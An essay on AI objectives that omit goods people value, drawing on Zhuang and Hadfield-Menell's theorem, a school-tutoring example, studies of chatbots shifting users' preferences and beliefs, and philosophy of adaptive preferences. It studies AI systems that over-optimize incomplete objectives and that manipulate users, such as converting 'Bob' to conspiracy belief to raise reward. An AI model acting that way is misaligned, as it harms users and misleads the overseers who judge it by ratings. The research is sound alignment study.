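Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point the system can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum.

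Their first theorem is that if the system raises its score as far as it can and the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been final. The result doesn't require the system to be hostile to the omitted good or to have any information about it.

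Suppose software divides 12 hours of a pupil's school week among mathematics (*a* hours), reading (*b* hours) and unhurried talk with a teacher (*c* hours). The true value of the week is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*. Each extra hour of an activity adds less value than the one before, so the best split is four hours of each. But if the objective counts only exam marks, represented by √*a* + √*b*, the software will move hours from talk to the exam subjects until no talk remains.

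| Mathematics, reading, talk (hours) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score rises from 4 to 4.90 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90. Removing the first two hours of talk lowers the true value by only 0.11, but removing the remaining two lowers it by 0.99. Parents who checked halfway through would find marks up by 12 per cent and their children hardly worse off.

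An incomplete objective can improve things at first. If the week had started with one hour each of mathematics and reading and ten of talk, its true value could have risen from 5.16 to 6 before it fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern in a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually drops below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designer includes.

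Losing an omitted good completely does not always leave people worse off. A pupil who began with 12 hours of talk and no lessons would rise from 3.46 to 4.90. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. In the school example, value stops falling at 4.90 because hours of talk cannot fall below zero. King Midas starved because he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and left out food.

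German foresters in the eighteenth century pursued a similarly narrow objective. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, retells how they planted timber trees at regular intervals and eliminated the undergrowth, and with it fruit, game, mosses and insects. Timber production increased, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms. These effects became visible only after several generations, but the foresters did get a warning, because what they had left out turned out to support the timber. In the school example the marks keep rising to the end, so nobody could tell from the score that anything was wrong.

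### When an omitted good survives

The theorem does not apply if the system gains nothing by reducing the omitted good. This may be because the good uses none of the same resources, or because something in the objective also provides it. Suppose a teacher gives the mathematics lessons, and each hour includes as much conversation as an hour set aside for talk. Software that counts only marks would schedule six hours of mathematics and six of reading, and the pupil would still get the equivalent of six hours of talk.

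A rule can also protect an omitted good. If the law guarantees three hours of talk a week, the software will assign 4.5 hours to each exam subject, and the week will be worth 5.97, almost the full six. The theorem assumes that the system maximizes its score, but many real systems stop well short of that. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have learned a lot from their training text about what people value, so they may preserve goods that nobody listed.

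But AI could separate goods that used to come together. In the school example, software that teaches mathematics without a teacher could produce the marks without the conversation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without people's participation. States invested in public education, for example, because they needed educated workers. If machines do the work, states may have less reason to provide it. People are also unlikely to have written such benefits into an objective, because they have never seen what happens when society stops depending on people.

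Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument without measurements. Its most doubtful step is the claim that people will lose their influence as they do less of the work, since citizens without jobs could still vote for good schools. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. An omitted good can be at risk even if that progress stalls, because software can already give some lessons without a teacher.

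### Correcting an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, one of which is to make the system leave every unnamed attribute at its starting level. They admit this is difficult because the system would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. It also requires a baseline. If talk had already fallen to one hour a week when the rule took effect, the rule would preserve one hour. Fisheries managers who aim for the stocks of the 1980s have the same problem.

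The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to improvement if people always name the attributes where a little more would add the most value for the resources it takes. The system must also waste no resources and change the world slowly enough for people to react between reviews.

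When the school week has five hours each of mathematics and reading and two of talk, another hour of talk would add more value than another hour of either subject. Reviewers who know this would add talk to the objective, and would have more reason to as talk became scarcer. But if they gave talk only half its proper weight, the software would settle on 1.33 hours of it instead of four. Reviewers who gave it no weight would see marks rise and renew the old objective every time. The proof assumes that people know what they value and that these values don't change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human rationality to later work.

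The reviewers can recognize the good without remembering it, but they have to think of it or meet someone who does. Someone who never had a long conversation with a teacher, for example, might still see the point of one.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that incomplete objectives are a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. Contracts between people are incomplete too, but people fill the gaps by considering what their community thinks is wrong. The paper recommends building AI systems that do the same. Such systems could protect many goods that nobody thought to name, but not a good whose loss the community has come to accept.

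Developers can also set out how a model should behave in a document called a model specification or constitution. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that training now often includes data that developers generate from such a document. Developers can use it to name goods that users' ratings miss, such as a user's independence, and can revise it when they discover an omission. But human feedback is still central to training, and it mostly records short-term preferences. Whom developers consult about a revision could matter as much as how often they make revisions. A retired teacher might ask why a tutoring system's principles don't mention conversation, a question that might not occur to pupils who have only ever had software tutors.

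### Systems that change the people who judge them

A person's preferences can also change because of what an AI system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this into a formal model. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total over *H* steps is:

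−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

A system that maximizes this total will therefore convert Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Similarly, a system scored on user satisfaction could raise its score either by supplying what users miss or by getting them to stop missing it. The second method would produce an adaptive preference.

Developers could try to prevent this by using only Bob's initial preferences. But if he was already a believer when they recorded those preferences, the system would keep him a believer and try to convert him back if he changed his mind. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year might not help, because he would probably ask for more of the same. This is a serious problem for any plan to correct an objective through regular feedback.

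Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risks rewarding influence that the person would not want or is so cautious that the system can do very little. The strictest rule allows only actions that every version of Bob would consider at least as good as having no system, which in his case means the system does nothing. These results show what different objectives would reward in simple, invented situations, not how often real systems manipulate people.

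In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a feedback loop in which AI systems learn beliefs from people and then repeat them to people, who mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Their evidence is a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of user data.

In the theorem, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people take their own measurements and also listen to the AI, whose estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group is then certain to become confident of a wrong answer if:

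(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. The theorem is about facts, which could include facts about the past, such as how much time teachers once spent talking with pupils. It assumes that people never talk to one another and never realize that they are counting evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, for example, could pull people back towards the truth.

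In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four controversial topics. In each round, they consulted an authority that summarized the group's own opinions. On every topic, the group ended up close to one extreme. But a language model told to trust an authority may defer to it much more easily than a person would.

The user data come from about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. On the main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers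 are not certain why the drops occurred. The range of questions people bring to a chatbot may also narrow without their values narrowing.

### Changes in what people want and write

Experiments on real people give better evidence that AI can change what they want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recalled an emotional experience and were randomly assigned to discuss it by text for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

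Before the conversation, about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group in the study preferred an AI. This suggests that most of the gap afterwards arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, rather than because AI drew people away from one another. A short conversation with a stranger, which most of them had not chosen, was enough to revive some demand for talking to people.

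In everyday life, fewer people may get that experience. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgment were still present about two weeks later, though only 47 young adults took part in the follow-up.

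Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer still. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. They warn that they could have missed some, because people may not notice such a change or may not return to the chatbot to mention it. They also could not have seen a change that took years, because they analysed each conversation separately.

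In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Developers who train a model on ratings like these could make such conversations more common.

People can also be satisfied with a result that they know has lost something. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than among those who wrote without one. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. They were still about as satisfied as the people who had no chatbot, so a developer who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the loss.

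The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, and some heavy users may have had no strong opinion to begin with. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021 and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students had, and in a common direction. They often changed it noticeably even when they were told only to correct the grammar.

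Other losses appear only when researchers compare many people's work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ideas from an AI made individual stories better but also more alike. In another experiment it cites, people who used a language model came up with more similar ideas as a group, although each felt more productive. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which shared AI help makes each person easier to understand but reduces the variety of language in the population. Writers who see only their own improved text have no reason to complain, so developers who collect feedback one user at a time may never hear that variety is missing.

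AI systems have also begun to review research papers. A detection tool classified 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as machine-written. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and machine reviews of the same papers. The machine reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and importance, and their scores were about a point higher on average. If the organizers relied on such reviews, a paper's importance would count for less, even though nobody had decided that it should.

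## What the evidence predicts for goods left out of an AI objective

Nobody has watched people forget a good that an AI system drove out, because such systems have not been in wide use for even one generation. Any prediction has to combine what researchers have found about fish, stars and children's freedom with what they know about AI objectives. The argument needs four premises:

1. An AI system's pursuit of its objective makes an omitted good decline.
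2. The decline is slow compared with a human generation.
3. People who knew the earlier state pass on little of what they know.
4. Whether anyone corrects the objective depends on the judgement of the people then living.

If all four premises are true, later reviewers will judge the objective by the standards of a world that has already lost much of the omitted good, and they are unlikely to ask for it back. Some premises have much better support than others.

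| Premise | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good declines | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and the foresters who planted only timber | Real systems often stop short of maximizing, and some omitted goods come with named ones | Good in theory, with few measurements |
| The decline is slow | Fish stocks, visible stars and children's freedom shrank over decades | AI has spread within a few years | Weak |
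| Little is passed on | Most Yangtze fishers who began in the 1990s or later had never heard of the paddlefish | People in Harbin knew their local history fairly well | Moderate for nature, weak for other goods |
| Correction depends on the living | Developers rely on users' ratings and on principles that people now living write | People have demanded goods they never had | Strong on who decides, weak on whether they need to remember |

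The argument depends on all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

The argument depends on the loss going uncorrected until few people remember the good, or until those who do have stopped talking about it. The loss doesn't have to be gradual, because people can also forget a sudden loss if it lasts long enough, as the case of the Yangtze paddlefish suggests.

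The evidence about transmission also comes mostly from people unlike those who would revise an AI objective. Most of the measures in Soga and Gaston's review come from farmers, fishers and others in similar work. Of the other 17 measures, 14 had a clear direction, and older people had the higher baseline in 12 of those. The pattern therefore extends beyond these occupations, but researchers have rarely studied officials or scientists. When Jones tested nature reserve managers, the more experienced ones did not have higher baselines.

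### Three generations with less time for one another

Suppose people spend 20 hours a week in unhurried time with others. AI systems then begin to plan their work, teach their children and answer their questions, with objectives that leave this time out, and the hours halve each generation. The table applies the earlier model of fading memory to this case. Elders' accounts have a weight of one half in both baseline columns. Records have a weight of zero in the first column and one tenth in the second.

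| Generation | Actual hours | Baseline without records | Baseline with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9 |

The loss a generation is aware of is the gap between its baseline and its actual hours. Without records, this gap is 5 hours in the first generation after the change, 5 in the second and 3.8 in the third, while the true loss grows from 10 hours to 15 and then 17.5. As things got worse, people would complain no more than their parents did, and eventually less. With records, the gap hardly changes, at 6, 7 and 6.5 hours. People's sense of loss would keep growing only if they gave records much more weight. With a weight of 0.3, for example, it would grow from 8 hours to 11 and then 12.

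In these examples, the third generation still asks for 6 or 9 hours, where its great-grandparents had 20, so its likely mistake is to ask for too little rather than nothing.

But people also pass on what they know through this good, because grandparents tell stories when nobody is in a hurry. If the weight of elders' accounts halves along with the hours, from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.125, the third generation's baseline without records falls to 3.1 hours. That is barely above the 2.5 hours it has, so that generation would have almost nothing to complain about. With records at a weight of 0.1, the baseline would be 5.1 hours. Records therefore matter most when the lost good is one that helped generations talk to each other.

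All these numbers are invented, and nobody keeps count of the unhurried time they spend with others. Time-use surveys can measure hours spent with others, but may not show whether those hours were unhurried.

### What "a few generations" requires

If a country has equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 80, then fifteen years after a good disappears, 76 per cent of adults will have been adults when people still had it. That share will fall to half after 31 years and to zero after 62. People who were ten when the good disappeared could talk about it for 70 years, which is close to Assmann's estimate of about eighty.

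The good passes out of living memory only if the AI objective and its replacements omit it for 60 to 80 years. Suppose reviewers have a 5 per cent chance each year of noticing and correcting the omission. The chance that it lasts 62 years is 0.95⁶², or about 4 per cent. If the yearly chance of correction instead starts at 5 per cent and shrinks in line with the share of adults who remember the good, the omission has about a 20 per cent chance of lasting that long. In this example, forgetting makes a lasting omission about five times as likely, though correction is still more likely.

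If reviewers had only a 1 per cent chance each year of correcting the omission, it would last the full 62 years more than half the time even if nobody forgot anything. The case for worrying about forgetting therefore depends on how readily institutions correct themselves while witnesses are still alive. Developers replace their models often, which gives them many opportunities to correct an omission, but if they reuse an old objective in a new model, they also keep its omissions. Correction may also become harder over time. For example, a school that has used software tutors for thirty years may have no teachers left to call back.

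### How AI differs from a fishery

Because AI is developing quickly, personal amnesia, in which people forget what they experienced themselves, is a nearer risk than generational amnesia. If software took over most teaching within fifteen years, three-quarters of adults would have had human teachers themselves, but they could forget what that was like.

However, researchers have found little clear evidence of that, and almost none in the survey of garden birds in south-east England. People may more often remember a change but stop mentioning it, as they seem to do with unusual weather. Developers who wait for complaints would miss such changes, but they could ask older users what has become scarcer since they were young.

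Unlike a fish stock, an AI system can also change what people want. If the shift towards AI in the 28-day study of ChatGPT users continued for years, people could come to want less human company even while they still remembered it well.

Digital archives are a reason for optimism. A fisherman's grandchild in 1950 could not easily look up the catches of 1850, but anyone with a chatbot trained on old text can ask what a school day was like in 1995 and get an answer in seconds. If people did this often, records would have far more influence than they had in most of the cases researchers have studied.

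A good historical record can exist without ordinary people knowing what is in it, as happened in China. Under the emperors, officials compiled local gazetteers as handover documents for their successors. Turvey notes that several gazetteers mention animals that have since vanished from the region. A text from as early as 80 CE describes Hainan as having no tigers, and other evidence shows that Père David's deer survived there until at least the nineteenth century. Yet no villager in the Hainan survey named the deer as an animal that had disappeared, though some might have recognized a picture of it.

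People look up the past when they already suspect it was different. A child who asks a software tutor for help with fractions has no reason to ask whether teachers used to chat with their pupils. The tutor could mention it unprompted, but it probably won't if its objective doesn't reward doing so. Later models will also learn from later text, more and more of which will come from people who grew up with software tutors.

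Some goods may never enter the archive. Tribe (1974), in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, describes how this happened in environmental planning. Analysts were under pressure to express everything in one unit, such as dollars, and tended to drop whatever was hard to convert. They worked for clients with strong interests at stake, so their analysis was likely to overlook values spread thinly over many people, values that eroded gradually, and the interests of people not yet born. Unhurried company fits all three descriptions. It also has no agreed name or unit, and it leaves nothing like a catch record or a skeleton.

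Fisheries collapse at different times in different places, so people on one coast can often see what another coast has lost. English parents can still look to Germany to see children walking home alone. If schools everywhere bought the same few tutoring systems, such comparisons would become harder to make.

Unlike the paddlefish, human company can be brought back, because any two people with a free afternoon can spend it talking. They may do so by chance, during a power cut or a long illness, and discover that they like it. It is therefore hard to imagine people completely forgetting a good that they can make for themselves.

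People also keep noticing changes that hurt them. Soga and Gaston suggest that farmers in poor countries are sensitive to the climate because a change in it can destroy their crops, which might explain why the difference between old and young was less consistent in climate studies. People who lack company may feel lonely just as immediately, but they could complain of loneliness without knowing what used to prevent it.

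### If nobody misses it

All this assumes that losing a good matters even if nobody misses it. Martin Krieger questioned this in a 1973 *Science* article, *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments, and that a society could teach them to want whatever it can provide cheaply. Krieger thought plastic trees could give most people the feeling of experiencing nature, and guessed that there was "very little wrong with them".

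Tribe reports that Los Angeles County put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard where a new culvert had left too little soil for living ones. Vandals tore some of them down, and the county stopped installing them.

Krieger's argument applies to the school example. If pupils in 2100 are happy with software tutors and have never heard of long talks with a teacher, none of them wants something they can't have. If satisfying people's wants is all that matters, there is nothing to correct. Telling the pupils about the past would even be a mistake, because they might start to want such talks. Few people would accept this last conclusion, which suggests that most of us care about more than whether wants are satisfied.

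The philosopher Brian Barry imagined people walking on artificial turf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang. If they did not miss real grass, trees and birds, Barry wrote, "something horrible would have happened" to them. This is an intuition without an argument, and philosophers have tried several ways of arguing for it.

In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Someone who counts only satisfied wants would still say that he loses nothing by going without.

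Elster also argues that a theory based on satisfying wants gives no guidance if people can adapt to anything. Every possible school would eventually satisfy its pupils, so their satisfaction would be no reason to build one kind rather than another. Developers who judge an AI system by its users' satisfaction face the same serious problem. In practice, people do not adapt to everything, as the mood of social media posts in extreme weather suggests, so satisfaction is still somewhat informative.

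The fable of the fox and the grapes fits a forgotten good imperfectly, because the fox could see the grapes. Elster describes people who spare themselves the pain of wanting what they can't get, but a child who has never heard of grapes has no such pain to avoid. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) distinguishes preferences that change, like the fox's, from those that form to suit the circumstances in the first place. It argues that many preferences of both kinds are fully rational, depending on how the person who has them appraises them. That seems right for people who know the alternatives, but someone who has forgotten a good can't appraise going without it until somebody describes it.

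According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous, while Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object on other grounds. Nussbaum judges people's lives by a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, including living with concern for animals and plants. If people do not want something on the list because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit, she treats that preference as deformed. The pupils of 2100 would lack the desire out of ignorance, so a list like this could protect a good that nobody remembers to ask for.

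In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns warns that a group brought up to expect little may leave important goods off a list it draws up democratically. AI developers who consult the public about a model's principles could have the same problem. If philosophers write the list instead, they may impose their own tastes. Barry thought it presumptuous to choose a way of life for future people and proposed leaving them a range of options.

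It is hard to say what counts as a good range of options. Zwarthoed shows in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* that we can't judge a range just by counting the options in it. A world might lose a rare warbler and gain a vaccine against the common cold, and the total would stay the same. The choice of whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower would also count as much as the choice of a career.

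Zwarthoed draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an autonomous life needs varied options. Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food and water, whose only choices are trivial. In his account, people have an innate drive to move about, use their bodies and senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds, and an adequate range of options lets them do all of these. On this view, the contented people among the plastic trees could still have been wronged if the loss of real trees and birds kept them from fully using some of these capacities.

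But an artificial world also offers exercise, art and mathematics, and Zwarthoed admits that it might be varied enough. The case for real nature rests on evidence that is suggestive at best. In one experiment, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city. But if such benefits depend on liking nature, people who had learned to prefer plastic might not get them. Zwarthoed relies more on the idea that living things are complex and not designed by humans, and so might develop people's capacities in a way that artefacts can't.

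The case for unhurried company seems stronger, because it is harder to see how people could fully exercise their capacity for affection without each other. Whether software could do as well as human company is still an empirical question, and experiments lasting minutes or weeks can't settle it.

Tribe's more radical answer is that major choices about nature shape people's wants as well as serve them. A planner who treats wants as fixed is therefore like someone "firing at a moving target" tied to their own arm. Tribe holds that people must choose what they will want in order to be free, and that they need principles outside their wants to do so. Developers face the same difficulty when an AI system changes the preferences they use to judge it.

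Tribe also warns against defending a good only because it satisfies people's wants. Someone who feels a duty to save a wilderness from strip mining may tell a court that hikers will enjoy it, because courts listen to claims about human interests. Over time, arguing this way can weaken the sense of duty itself. Similarly, parents who defend conversation at school only because it makes pupils happier have no argument left for it if software makes pupils happier than conversation does.

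Tribe proposes recognizing rights in natural objects, so that policy no longer rests on human wants alone. This may help a forest, but it cannot help unhurried company, because that does not exist apart from the people who enjoy it.

Krieger's objection shows that a forgotten good is not always a loss worth repairing. Zwarthoed agrees that no generation can be expected to preserve every way of life people once valued. But people's contentment is not enough to show that nothing of value was lost, because they could have become content by forgetting what they had.

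### Forgetting, adapting and changing one's mind

Three people might tell a developer in a survey that they don't want more time with human teachers, for reasons that would each call for a different response. The first has never heard that pupils used to have it. The second remembers it but stopped hoping for it years ago. The third knows exactly what it was like and prefers the free afternoon that software tutors make possible.

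| What happened | Does the person know of the good? | If someone describes it and offers a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | The description alone may create a wish for it |
| Adapting | Yes | The description changes little, but a real chance of having it may revive the wish |
| Changing one's mind | Yes | The person still declines, for reasons that do not depend on its being unavailable |

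Many changes of mind are sound. For example, someone who knows that people once talked for hours while washing clothes at the river can still prefer a washing machine. An AI system that preserved every old practice out of caution would ignore such judgements.

The test in the table can fail in both directions. Pupils may need more than a week to learn to enjoy being taught by a human, or they may like it only because it is new. Someone who has adapted may also give sincere reasons for declining that are really a way of accepting the situation.

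Robeyns passes on warnings from the philosopher Serene Khader about diagnosing adaptation in others. Observers may blame a person's psychology for a lack of choices. The English boy who preferred the yard to an empty street is a possible example. Observers may also overlook a sensible trade-off or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably not have formed in good ones.

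Evidence on how common adaptation is remains mixed. Tania Burchardt found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether British sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. David Clark concluded that research on poorer countries gives only limited support to the idea that adaptation is widespread. Developers therefore have no good reason to assume that contented users must have adapted.

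### What might keep an omitted good in view

Dated records are most useful for correcting officials, as with the Australian snapper, if they start early enough. The equivalent for AI would be for a school system to measure, before it buys software tutors, how much time pupils spend talking with teachers.

Records have less effect on what the public wants. Soga and Gaston say that environmental information often has only a limited and short-lived effect. They hope virtual reality will make such information more vivid and so more effective.

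A record can also set a minimum that stays in force when nobody remembers the reason for it. Tribe describes how planners can do this for a value that has no price. They state it as a constraint, such as a required level of water quality, and work out what they would have to give up to meet it. In the school example with 12 hours to divide, guaranteeing three hours of talk lowers the exam score from 4.90 to 4.24. Parents can then decide whether the talk is worth the lower score. But a later generation may repeal a rule whose purpose it doesn't understand, so the rule should come with an explanation.

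Historical reconstruction can help when nobody kept a record at the time. Soga and Gaston report growing efforts to work out what nature was like before large-scale human impact, using ecological, historical and archaeological evidence. They consider accurate information about the past almost the only way to raise people's baselines soon for problems where recovery is slow, such as climate change and depleted fish stocks. Reconstruction also has better evidence of practical results than most safeguards, in the restored oyster reefs of southern Australia.

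A historian studying how people spent unhurried time together would have much less evidence. Letters, diaries and novels describe conversations, but writers chose the memorable ones. Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE, wrote that people who rarely saw living elephants could imagine one from its bones. Conversations leave no such remains, so historians would have to guess more and could easily romanticize the past.

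Soga and Gaston argue that the most direct remedy is to restore the good itself, even if only in a few places, so that people can experience it. Zwarthoed gives a reason this might work better than an archive. Suppose a generation cut down its trees but left seeds in a bank. Its descendants could plant them, but having never seen a tree, they might not think it worth the effort. Similarly, people who knew human teaching only from a description in a digital archive might not think it worth reviving, whereas a school that still had human teachers would let them experience it.

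Nobody has tested the seed-bank argument directly. It gets some support from the finding that people regained interest in human company after texting with a stranger for five minutes. Having a few schools without software tutors would also let researchers compare pupils who have unhurried talk with pupils who don't, which they can't do from records alone. The comparison would be fair only if the schools were chosen at random, because otherwise parents who value conversation would seek them out.

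Older people's testimony costs little to collect and is often detailed, and a witness can answer questions that nobody thought to put in a survey. But a community can forget what it has lost even while witnesses are alive and nearby, as happened on the Yangtze. Turvey adds that communities change what they pass on with each generation, and that the social changes that erode traditional knowledge often also change how the generations talk to each other.

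Witnesses can also be wrong. Because of the illusion of moral decline, older people might say that schools have become less kind whether or not they have. Developers who invite retired teachers to review a tutoring system's principles should check the teachers' recollections against records where they can.

Robeyns describes a gentler method, which researchers have used in a South African township and elsewhere. The researcher discusses people's lives and hopes with them, rather than telling them what they ought to want, and together they look for changes worth making. Retired teachers and current pupils at a school could hold such a discussion before each revision of the tutoring software's objective. Someone should write down what the teachers say, with dates and places, so that reviewers can consult it after the teachers have died.
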